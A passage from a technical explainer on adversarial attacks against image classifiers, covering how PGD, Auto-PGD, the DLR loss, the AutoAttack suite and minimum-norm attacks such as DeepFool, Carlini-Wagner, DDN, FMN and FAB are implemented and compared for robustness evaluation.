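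To choose a random starting point under L∞, toolkits usually add an independent, uniformly distributed number between −ε and ε to each pixel value. For L2, a comment in Torchattacks' code describes the start as a uniformly random point, but the code picks a random direction and then a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and ε, so half of the starts are within ε/2 of the original image. A point drawn uniformly from a 3,072-dimensional ball has an even chance of being more than 0.9997ε from the centre, because almost all the volume is next to the surface. Captum, a PyTorch library for explaining models, adjusts the distance to account for this, so it nearly always starts at the edge of the budget.

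A small coding error can make the random start deterministic. IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*, an adaptation of CleverHans's PyTorch version, sets the lower limit of the random numbers with the expression `-rand_minmax if rand_minmax else eps`. The minus sign applies only to `rand_minmax`, so if the user doesn't set that parameter, both limits equal ε and the start brightens every pixel by exactly ε.

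On the three-pixel model with ε = 0.04, this starting point is (0.54, 0.24, 1.00), with a margin of 0.15. The second and third pixels are already where the attacker wants them, but the first has to fall by 0.08 instead of 0.04. PGD with steps of 0.01 needs eight steps to bring the margin to −0.01, twice as many as from the original image.

### Torchattacks, line by line

The L∞ version of PGD in Torchattacks follows the loop closely:

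1. It copies the images and labels to the processor that holds the model. The labels are a required argument.
2. If the random start is on, it adds uniform noise between −ε and ε and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.
3. At each step, it marks the current images as variables that need a gradient and gets the model's logits for them.
4. It computes the cross-entropy with the correct labels. For a targeted attack, it uses the target labels and puts a minus sign in front of the loss, so the rest of the code can always increase the number.
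5. It asks PyTorch for the gradient with respect to the images alone, which leaves the weights and their stored gradients untouched.
6. It adds `alpha * grad.sign()` to the images.
7. It subtracts the original images, limits the difference to ±ε, adds it back and clips to the range from 0 to 1.

The seventh line has to measure the difference from the original images. If it used the previous step's images, each step could add another ε and the total change would have no limit. The documentation requires images on a scale of 0 to 1 because the code's limits are fixed at those values.

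The function returns the images from the last step, even if an earlier step gave a better result. The file contains no check that ε and the step size are compatible.

### CleverHans's older version

The TensorFlow version of PGD in CleverHans computes each step by calling the library's fast gradient method with the step size as the budget, then projects the result and repeats. The code clips to the pixel range twice per step, once inside the fast gradient method and once after projection. According to a comment in the code, the second clip is there because subtracting the original image and adding it back can introduce small rounding errors.

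The code clips pixel values only if the user specifies a pixel range, which is not set by default. When the user gives a range, the code also checks that the input lies within it and, for L∞, that ε is no larger than its width. The ε check would catch the mistake of using ε = 8 for images on a 0–1 scale, but not the opposite mistake of using ε = 0.3 for images on a 0–255 scale.

If the user supplies no label, the code uses the class that the model predicts, as ART does. It determines this class once, before the loop starts. If it recomputed the prediction at every step, the attack would start pushing the image away from the wrong label as soon as it succeeded, and might push it back to the right one.

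CleverHans accepts L2 and L∞, but for L1 it stops with an error that refers users to a separate attack, SparseL1Descent. The best L1 step changes only one pixel value, so ten steps could alter at most ten. Steps can also be wasted. In the three-pixel image, x₃ has the largest gradient entry but can rise by only 0.02, after which further steps on that pixel have no effect.

A setting that is off by default deals with this problem by ignoring gradient entries for pixels that are already at the end of the range and would move beyond it. In the L2 example above, the whole step would go to the first two pixels once x₃ reached 1, and the attack would succeed at the seventh step instead of the eleventh.

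### ART, Foolbox and the defaults

PGD in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox offers more settings than the other versions, including several random starts, momentum, and a mask that protects chosen pixels from change. One option draws ε at random from a truncated normal distribution and scales the step to match. Researchers have suggested this for training with FGSM, but according to the documentation, its effectiveness with PGD is untested. Goudout added support for all norms in PGD, according to Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0* release notes.

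Foolbox has one PGD class per norm, and the user sets the step size as a fraction of ε. By default, PGD for L2 takes 50 steps of 0.025ε. BIM is a separate attack that starts from the original image and by default takes 10 steps of 0.2ε.

The defaults for L∞ differ widely. In the table, "reach" is the number of steps times the step size, which is the furthest a pixel value could move if its gradient always had the same sign.

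| Library | ε | Step size | Steps | Random start | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | yes | 2.5ε |
| CleverHans (TensorFlow) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | yes | 1.7ε |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | no | 33ε |
| Foolbox | set in the call | ε/30 | 40 | yes | 1.3ε |
| SecML-Torch | none | none | none | no | set by user |

An attack that starts from the original image can move a pixel value to either edge of the budget if its steps add up to ε. After a random start, a value may have to travel up to 2ε. With the default settings, about a third of the values in Foolbox and a sixth in CleverHans start too far from the edge they are moving towards to reach it, ignoring any that the limits of the pixel range would stop first. An attack can succeed without every value reaching its edge, but the user can add steps to let values travel the full distance.

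Changing ε and leaving everything else alone is riskier. Suppose a user wants the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.031:

- CleverHans stops with an error, because the default step of 0.05 is larger than ε.
- ART runs, but with a step of 0.1, more than three times the budget. Wherever a pixel value starts, a step of that size carries it past the edge and projection brings it back. As long as no gradient entry is zero, every value is always at one end of its allowed interval, and the attack never tries anything in between.
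- Foolbox scales the step down to about 0.001.

A Torchattacks user who raises ε to 0.3 for MNIST still gets the default ten steps of 2/255. Together, these steps can change a pixel by at most 0.078, about a quarter of ε, so the final perturbation is mostly the random noise added at the start.

ART used to limit the step size too. It later allowed steps larger than ε, including an infinite step that goes straight to the edge, according to the release notes that Safety reproduces. SecML-Torch avoids unsuitable defaults by making the user choose ε, the step size and the number of steps. When it runs Foolbox's code, it passes the step as an absolute size, so Foolbox's automatic scaling doesn't apply.

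### Batch averages and the length of a step

Attacks process many images at once, and PyTorch's cross-entropy function returns the average loss over the batch by default. If the model is in evaluation mode, the gradient for each image in a batch of N is therefore 1/N of what it would be if the image were alone.

Averaging the loss over a batch of N images divides each image's gradient by N. This doesn't affect FGSM or L∞ PGD, which use only the gradient's sign. It doesn't affect normalised L2 steps either, because the gradient and its norm shrink by the same factor, but the code must compute a separate norm for each image rather than one for the whole batch.

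An attack that adds α · g without normalising g does depend on the batch size. For the three-pixel image, the gradient entry for x₃ is about 1.8, so with α = 0.01 the first step raises x₃ by 0.018. In a batch of 32, the same code raises it by less than 0.0006. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removes this dependence, but unnormalised steps still shrink almost to zero when the model is very confident, much as in Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors.

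CleverHans's PGD calls the fast gradient method for every step, and for L2 that method divides the gradient by its norm. A software package from Madry's research group also normalises the gradient, but a user in the GitHub thread *Bug in ProjectedGradientDescent implementation* could not find the same step in CleverHans. Another user replied that normalising departs from projected gradient descent as the optimisation literature defines it, though for L2 a different step size for each image could cancel the effect. The discussion ended without a decision.

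Taking the sign of the gradient or normalising it doesn't help if the computed gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a sign step leaves the pixel unchanged, and an L2 step would divide zero by zero. Torchattacks adds a small constant to the norm before dividing. ART replaces undefined gradient entries with zero and logs a warning so that a long run still returns a result, according to the notes in Safety.

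## Automatic step sizes, the choice of loss and the AutoAttack suite

PGD users must choose the step size and the loss function, and a poor choice of either can make a model look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two causes of such overestimates. They proposed both a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. They combined these with two existing attacks in a suite called AutoAttack, which became the usual test for new defences.

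### The trouble with a fixed step

In the previous section's one-pixel example, PGD kept stepping over the point where the loss was highest. A smaller step can settle on a local maximum, but usually the nearest one, where the loss may not be very high.

Croce and Hein ran 1,000 iterations of PGD with momentum on four robust models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, with seven step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with very small steps, which did not give better final results. The number of iterations is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength.

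A badly chosen step size can even make PGD weaker than FGSM. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this for cybersecurity classifiers that take tabular data instead of images. A step of 0.01 gave the weakest PGD attack tested, and PGD overtook FGSM only with steps of 0.05 or more. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1. The paper recommends scaling the step with ε.

### Auto-PGD

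With Auto-PGD (APGD), the user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of an L∞ budget, so a pixel value can cross from one edge to the other in a single update. The first update is an ordinary PGD step. Each later one adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

z = project(xₖ + η · direction(g))

xₖ₊₁ = project(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

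Here "project" keeps the image within both the budget and the pixel range. The momentum setting of 0.75 is the weight of the new step, and the previous move gets the remaining 0.25.

The one-pixel example, where the margin was 0.010 − t + 20t² and ε was 0.04, shows what momentum does. Without it, steps of 2ε would send the pixel back and forth between shifts of 0.04 and −0.04, and the model would classify the image correctly at both. With momentum, the attack succeeds at the third update:

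| Update | Shift t | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| 2 | −0.010 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.015 | −0.0005 |

APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each interval after that is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, down to a minimum of 6%. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

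- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far has not risen since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step there.

The condition on the highest loss detects cycles. If the loss repeatedly makes three small rises and one large drop, 75% of the updates raise it, but the attack makes no progress.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. In the one-pixel example, only 8 of the first 22 updates raise the loss, so APGD halves the step from 0.08 to 0.04 and resumes from t = 0.015. With 100 iterations, the step can shrink to as little as ε/128.

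The schedule scales with the number of iterations, so a longer run takes large steps for longer. In the experiment on four models, longer APGD runs raised the loss more slowly at first but ended with a higher loss.

The APGD attack in Torchattacks runs for 10 iterations by default, a tenth of the number AutoAttack uses. Rounding puts the first checkpoint after two iterations and another after every iteration after that, which leaves almost no time for exploration. At the first checkpoint, the code compares the loss after the first update with a placeholder of zero, because the list it checks doesn't include the loss at the starting point. Cross-entropy is almost always above zero, so this update counts as an increase even if the loss fell. The DLR loss, described below, is never above zero while the model classifies the image correctly, so the update doesn't count as an increase. In a 10-iteration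 run with DLR, the code therefore halves the step at the first checkpoint for every image that the model still classifies correctly.

Unlike the library's PGD, its APGD saves an altered image whenever the model misclassifies it, so a later step can't undo a success.

### How large logits erase the cross-entropy gradient

A good step size is no help if the gradient is zero. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its probability. The cross-entropy loss for the correct class y is

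CE = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Its derivative is p_y − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and pᵢ with respect to any other logit. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

The attack thus lowers the correct class's logit and raises each other class's logit in proportion to that class's probability. In the first section's example, with probabilities of 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for frog, the weights are −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10.

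All these weights approach zero as the model becomes more confident. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter to an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But most models run in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds:

| Gap between the top two logits | Weight of the correct class | Weight of the next class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 120 | 0 | 0 |

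Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. With a gap of 30, p_y is closer to 1 than that, so it rounds to exactly 1 and the term for the correct class becomes zero. The other weight stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers are much more finely spaced near zero. The attack can therefore still raise the wrong classes' logits, but it no longer lowers the correct one. With a gap of 120, the next class's probability is about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, far below the smallest positive 32-bit number, so it also rounds to zero. Every gradient entry is then zero, and the image never changes.

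Multiplying all the logits by a constant can cause this without changing any label. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective, but simply dividing the logits by a constant gave a much lower robust accuracy. In their later tests of the unmodified model, APGD with cross-entropy left it 79.67% accurate, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images. APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss reduced its accuracy to 41.16%.

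### The margin loss and the difference of logits ratio

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced as an attack objective, avoids probabilities altogether:

CW = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

This loss is the negative of the margin in the previous section's examples, and it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient with respect to the logits is 1 for the largest wrong logit and −1 for the correct one, however confident the model is. But the loss still depends on the scale of the logits. For logits of 120, 0 and −30, with the first class correct, the loss is −120, and dividing the logits by 10 changes it to −12. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient.

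Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the same logits, DLR = −(120 − 0)/(120 + 30) = −0.8. Dividing them by 10 gives −(12 − 0)/(12 + 3), which is also −0.8, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the model is right and becomes positive when it is wrong. Because of the denominator, maximizing the loss also favors raising the second class's logit relative to the third's, which brings the second class closer to overtaking the correct one.

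DLR needs at least three classes. The targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with the target's logit, and the third-largest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-largest. Without the second change, a target in third place would make the numerator and denominator equal, so the loss would be a constant −1 and its gradient would be zero.

### The 2020 comparison

Croce and Hein tested both ideas on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. They ran PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes, ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, for six versions in all. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table gives the number of models on which APGD beat the best of the six. Its averages compare APGD with the version that was most often the best, PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

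| Loss | APGD beat all six | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average by more than four points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. A few extreme failures account for much of the loss's effect. One model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% against APGD with cross-entropy and 0% against APGD with targeted DLR, and a single gap that large shifts an average over 43 models by two points.

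The margin loss did about as well as DLR on most models, but at worst it was 21 points behind, and it was never more than 5 points ahead. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein think these defences distort the loss so much that following the gradient closely is a mistake, and that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search.

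### The four parts of AutoAttack

Each attack fails on some models, so AutoAttack runs four and counts the model as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds. The attacks run in the order shown below, each on only the images that the earlier ones failed on. The two right-hand columns, from Croce and Hein's tests on 49 deterministic models, show how often each attack alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's own paper had reported, and the most it fell behind the best of the four on any model.

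| Attack | Settings | Below the reported figure | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | 21 of 49 | 89 points |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 45 of 49 | under 12 points |
| FAB, targeted | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 39 of 49 | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 17 of 49 | 70 points |

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses the model's scores but no gradients; later sections explain both. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image.

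The first release used untargeted DLR and FAB attacks. Croce and Hein switched to targeted versions in August 2020 to make the suite faster, more accurate and usable with many classes, according to the documentation of their *AutoAttack* software (2020). Untargeted FAB computes a gradient for every class, which is impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Targeting also helps APGD. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% after five restarts with untargeted DLR and 35.93% after nine targeted runs.

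The user supplies the norm, ε and a function that returns logits for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The software supports L∞, L2 and, since March 2021, L1. AutoAttack+, a version that requires more computation, adds untargeted attacks with five restarts each.

Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used an attack that needed far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Some papers had computed their figures on only part of the test set, which could explain small differences but not drops of 30 points.

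Croce and Hein also tested nine configurations of models with a random component. AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy for all nine, by more than 10 percentage points for seven of them. They recommended the suite as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

### Unsuitable models and warnings

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use AutoAttack as the standard test for a public leaderboard of robust models, and they exclude three types of model that it may not test reliably:

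- Models whose input gradient is zero almost everywhere, for example because they round the pixel values first. Gradient attacks get no direction from them.
- Models with random components. Their gradients are noisy, and their answer to the same image can vary.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. Backpropagating through that process is difficult or very expensive.

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomized models. It runs only APGD, with the cross-entropy and untargeted DLR losses, and averages 20 gradient calculations at each step. Cross-entropy helps because it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the predicted label changes, so the altered image is more likely to fool the model again on the next run.

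Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, however, that AutoAttack judges each altered image by a single evaluation. If a randomized model misclassifies an image one time in ten and happens to do so during that evaluation, AutoAttack records a success and stops working on the image, although the model will usually classify it correctly. Their modified version changes how the software selects these images.

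The software warns users when a model appears to violate one of the three restrictions. It also warns them if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. An attack that can use gradients should do at least as well as one that can't, so this result suggests that the gradients are misleading.

A model by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, prompted the warning. AutoAttack lowered that accuracy to 18.50%, with Square Attack responsible for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.40%. Because the warning depends on Square Attack succeeding, a defence that hides its gradients and also resists Square Attack will not trigger it, even if an attack designed for that defence would succeed.

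### Faster and stronger alternatives

Most of AutoAttack's running time may be unnecessary for ordinary robust models. In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, adding one attack at a time. The table gives their L∞ results for a standard robust model and for one that masks its gradients. Query counts are averages per image, with each forward or backward pass counted as one query.

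| Attacks run | Success, standard model | Queries, standard model | Success, masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 64.3% |
| + APGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 86.5% |

On the standard model, FAB and Square Attack took more than three-quarters of the queries and found nothing new. The results were almost the same on two other standard models. On the masked model, Square Attack added 11 points. Dropping Square Attack therefore saves time only when the tester already knows that the gradients are reliable, and it removes a test that could show they aren't.

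Other researchers have tried to replace AutoAttack with something faster. In 2022, *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* criticised the "massive number of iterations" that AutoAttack needs. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, wanted to test models on a million images, for which AutoAttack was too slow. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) maximises the highest probability assigned to any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. Its step size falls from 2ε to zero on a fixed schedule, whereas APGD adjusts its step size according to the attack's progress.

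Xie and colleagues tested 29 leading models from RobustBench under L∞. PMA alone gave a robust accuracy within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's on every model, in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Adding a targeted APGD attack gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29, in about a quarter of the time.

A loss based on probabilities suits these models because their probabilities rarely come close to 0 or 1. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that most of the L∞-robust models they examined were underconfident. On a model with a logit gap of 120, the gradient of PMA's loss would vanish, as cross-entropy's does. Neither PMA nor the version with APGD includes a gradient-free attack.

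APGD uses one step size for all the pixels of an image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) proposes AdaMI, an attack that scales each pixel's step separately, using momentum built up over earlier gradients instead of the sign function.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge to AutoAttack's design in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They object that AutoAttack tests a single ε, doesn't show how close it came to the best achievable attack, and can't trade accuracy for speed. Their replacement combines attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, so one run gives a robust accuracy for every ε. The user chooses a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. A greedy algorithm selected the attacks for each limit by repeatedly adding whichever attack gave the most improvement per query on 17 training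 models.

One of those attacks is a new version of APGD that changes ε as it runs. After a success, it shrinks ε towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure, it expands ε. When it halves the step size, it returns to the best adversarial example instead of the point with the highest loss.

Scionis and colleagues compared the new suites with AutoAttack on 13 models they had not used to build the suites. They scored each suite by how closely its curve of robust accuracy against ε matched the best results from their whole pool of attacks. With 12,000 queries, the new suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models under L∞, 12 under L2 and all 13 under L1.

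The advantage is clearest under L2, where the new suite matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 models with 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 at its standard ε. Under L∞, both suites scored above 98% on all 13 models, so there was little room for improvement. The comparison somewhat favours the new suite, because its attacks come from the same pool that defines a perfect score and AutoAttack's curve was pieced together from runs at ten values of ε.

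Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues said in their RobustBench paper that they would adopt a new standard attack if it needed no tuning and consistently beat AutoAttack on a wide range of models with a similar amount of computation. AutoAttack's code was last updated in May 2024, but RobustBench's ranking still relies on it, as Scionis and colleagues note.

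## Attacks that search for the smallest successful change

PGD and APGD need a perturbation budget set in advance. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so a single run shows which budgets would be enough to fool the model on each image. Gradient descent can't directly enforce the constraint that the label must change, because the predicted label provides no useful gradient.

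### Why the label gives no direction

The attacker wants to minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y. Gradient descent on the norm alone never leaves the original image, where the norm is already zero. The label condition gives no direction either, because the predicted label changes only at decision boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

PGD enforces its constraints by projection, which works because the perturbation budget and the pixel range have simple, known shapes. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) point out that a constraint on the model's prediction can't be enforced this way. To project onto the set of misclassified images, the attacker would have to know the boundary of that set, which is what the attacker is trying to find.

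Most minimum-norm attacks use the margin because it changes gradually and reaches zero at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score.

### DeepFool

For a linear model with two classes, the nearest point on the boundary has an exact formula. If w is the gradient of the margin m, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is

δ = −m · w/‖w‖₂²

and its length is m/‖w‖₂. The three-pixel model has m = 0.19 and w = (2, −1, −4), so the distance is 0.19/√21 = 0.0415.

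*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended this to neural networks by treating the network as linear around the current image, moving to the boundary of that linear model, and repeating until the label changes. With one pixel, this is Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. In the earlier one-pixel example, with a margin of 0.010 − t + 20t², the total shifts after the first three steps are 0.0100, 0.0133 and 0.0138, and the true boundary is at 0.01382. The steps approach the boundary from the correctly classified side and never cross it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which increases the shift to 0.0141 and changes the label.

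When there are several classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each class's decision boundary by dividing the gap between the predicted class's logit and that class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. It then moves towards the nearest boundary, which may not be that of the class with the second-highest logit. For example, if the cat, dog and frog logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the gradients of the cat-dog and cat-frog gaps have lengths of 10 and 38, the estimated distance is 1.0/10 = 0.10 to the dog boundary and 1.9/38 = 0.05 to the frog boundary, so the attack moves towards frog.

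On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the earlier L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50. The average perturbations were similar in size, at 2.3% of the image's L2 length for DeepFool and 2.4% for L-BFGS. But DeepFool is greedy, and its later steps do not pull the image back towards the original. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it may not find the smallest perturbation.

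### What clipping afterwards costs

The formula also doesn't keep pixels within their valid range. On the three-pixel model, it gives δ = (−0.018, 0.009, 0.036), which would raise x₃ from 0.98 to 1.016. Clipping x₃ to 1 leaves a margin of 0.065, so the label stays the same.

The smallest valid perturbation uses all the room that x₃ has. Raising x₃ by 0.02 lowers the margin by 0.08, to 0.11. The other two pixels have to remove the rest, and the cheapest way to do that is to change them in proportion to their own gradient entries, by −0.044 and 0.022. The total length is

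√(0.044² + 0.022² + 0.020²) = 0.0531

which is 28% more than the distance that ignores the range.

An attack that clips after each step can still change the label if it continues from the clipped image, but slowly. The formula keeps assigning most of the change to x₃, which can't move, so each further step removes only 5/21 of the remaining margin. If the attack tests the image with the 2% overshoot after every step, the label changes at the fourteenth step. An attack that takes the range into account needs only one step on a linear model.

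### Carlini and Wagner's weighted objective

Carlini and Wagner replaced the label condition with a penalty. For L2, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(margin, 0)

where c sets how much a correct classification costs. In a targeted attack, the margin is the largest other logit minus the target's logit.

The attack needs a suitable c for every image. On the three-pixel model, with the pixel range enforced, x₃ reaches its limit at c = 0.01. For c at or above this value, the minimum lies at a margin of 0.11 − 2.5c as long as that is positive, so the attack reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.044. Bisection between 0 and 0.1 runs gradient descent in full for each value of c. It succeeds at 0.05, then fails at 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.04375, closing in on 0.044.

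A larger c wouldn't move the minimum in this linear example, but Carlini and Wagner found that in a network it makes the first steps move toward misclassification without limiting the distance, so the search ends at a worse solution. The smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best they found for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" compared seven objectives and found that some produced perturbations up to three times as large as others. Objectives based on the target class's probability do badly because that probability is almost flat near the original image and then rises steeply. A weight on the objective that is large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on. For one such objective, the average weight needed was about a million. Logits change much more evenly, so a single weight can suit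 the whole search.

To respect the pixel range, the attack optimises a new variable v for each pixel value instead of the value itself:

x′ = ½(tanh v + 1)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ always lies between 0 and 1, and the attack can use any optimiser without clipping. Clipping after each step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each variable's step separately.

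With this substitution, a small change in v moves a pixel less when the pixel is near either end of the range. At x₃ = 0.98, it moves the pixel about a thirteenth as far as it would move a mid-grey one. A pixel that starts at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite v, so the code uses a factor slightly larger than ½.

Another setting, κ, makes the attack continue until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. With κ = 0, the attack stops at the decision boundary, where even rounding pixel values to whole grey levels can undo the misclassification.

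Searching for c takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared objectives, they ran 20 rounds of bisection with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. A fixed c can't replace the search because the best value varies between images. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

### Adjusting the permitted size at each step

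Rony and colleagues' own attack, Decoupling Direction and Norm (DDN), has no weight to tune. The gradient determines the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule determines its L2 length:

```
δ = 0, ε = 1
repeat K times:
    if the model misclassifies x + δ:  ε = ε · (1 − γ)
    otherwise:                         ε = ε · (1 + γ)
    g = input gradient of the cross-entropy at x + δ
    δ = δ + α · g/‖g‖₂
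    δ = δ rescaled to length ε
    δ = clip(x + δ) − x
return the smallest successful perturbation
```

Near the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure. One decrease and one increase together multiply ε by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, each pair of steps shrinks ε by 0.25%, and the search gets finer.

DDN clips last, like DeepFool, but it still approaches the correct perturbation of 0.0531 on the three-pixel model. It keeps increasing ε while the attack fails, until the first two pixels make up for what x₃ can't contribute. On ImageNet, DDN attacked 1,000 images in under 10 minutes, while the Carlini-Wagner attack took over 35 hours and found larger untargeted perturbations.

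Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that always rescaling the perturbation to length ε suits L2 but not the sparse norms. Their attack, FMN, covers L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It uses projection instead, which shortens the perturbation only if it exceeds ε, so the attack can search inside the budget. FMN also replaces cross-entropy with the margin and shrinks γ during the run to damp the oscillation.

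FMN needs no initial ε. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary as DeepFool does and sets ε to the current perturbation's length plus that distance. For the three-pixel image, the first ε is 0.0415. This is too small because the estimate ignores the pixel range, so the attack has to increase it. *HO-FMN* (2024), a paper on tuning the attack, describes a version that starts with ε unlimited so that the first steps can explore freely.

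### Working along the boundary

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which AutoAttack includes, repairs both of DeepFool's weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, compute the nearest point that lies on the linearised boundary and within the pixel range together. They do this from the current image and again from the original, and call the two moves d and d₀. The next image is a weighted average:

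xₖ₊₁ = clip((1 − a)(xₖ + 1.05d) + a(x + 1.05d₀))

The weight a is ‖d‖/(‖d‖ + ‖d₀‖), capped at 0.1, and pulls the search towards the original image. The factor of 1.05 is an overshoot like DeepFool's. Whenever the model misclassifies the new image, FAB records that image and moves 10% of the way back towards the original, which usually brings the search close to the boundary again. At the end, FAB refines the best result with a short search along the line to the original.

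On the three-pixel model, the first step changes the label with a perturbation of length 0.0554. After the backward move, the second step brings the length to 0.0534, within 1% of the minimum.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five L2 budgets each. Average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 restarts. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB under L2, with average robust accuracy of 31.8% against 33.2%.

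FAB has no step size, and multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't affect it, because the constant cancels when the attack divides the margin by the length of the margin's gradient. Pang and colleagues proposed a new training loss as a defence, and a CIFAR-10 network trained with it appeared 90.2% robust against PGD with cross-entropy. Dividing the network's logits by a million lowered that figure to 12.9% or less, depending on the step size. FAB lowered it to 0.3% without rescaling the logits.

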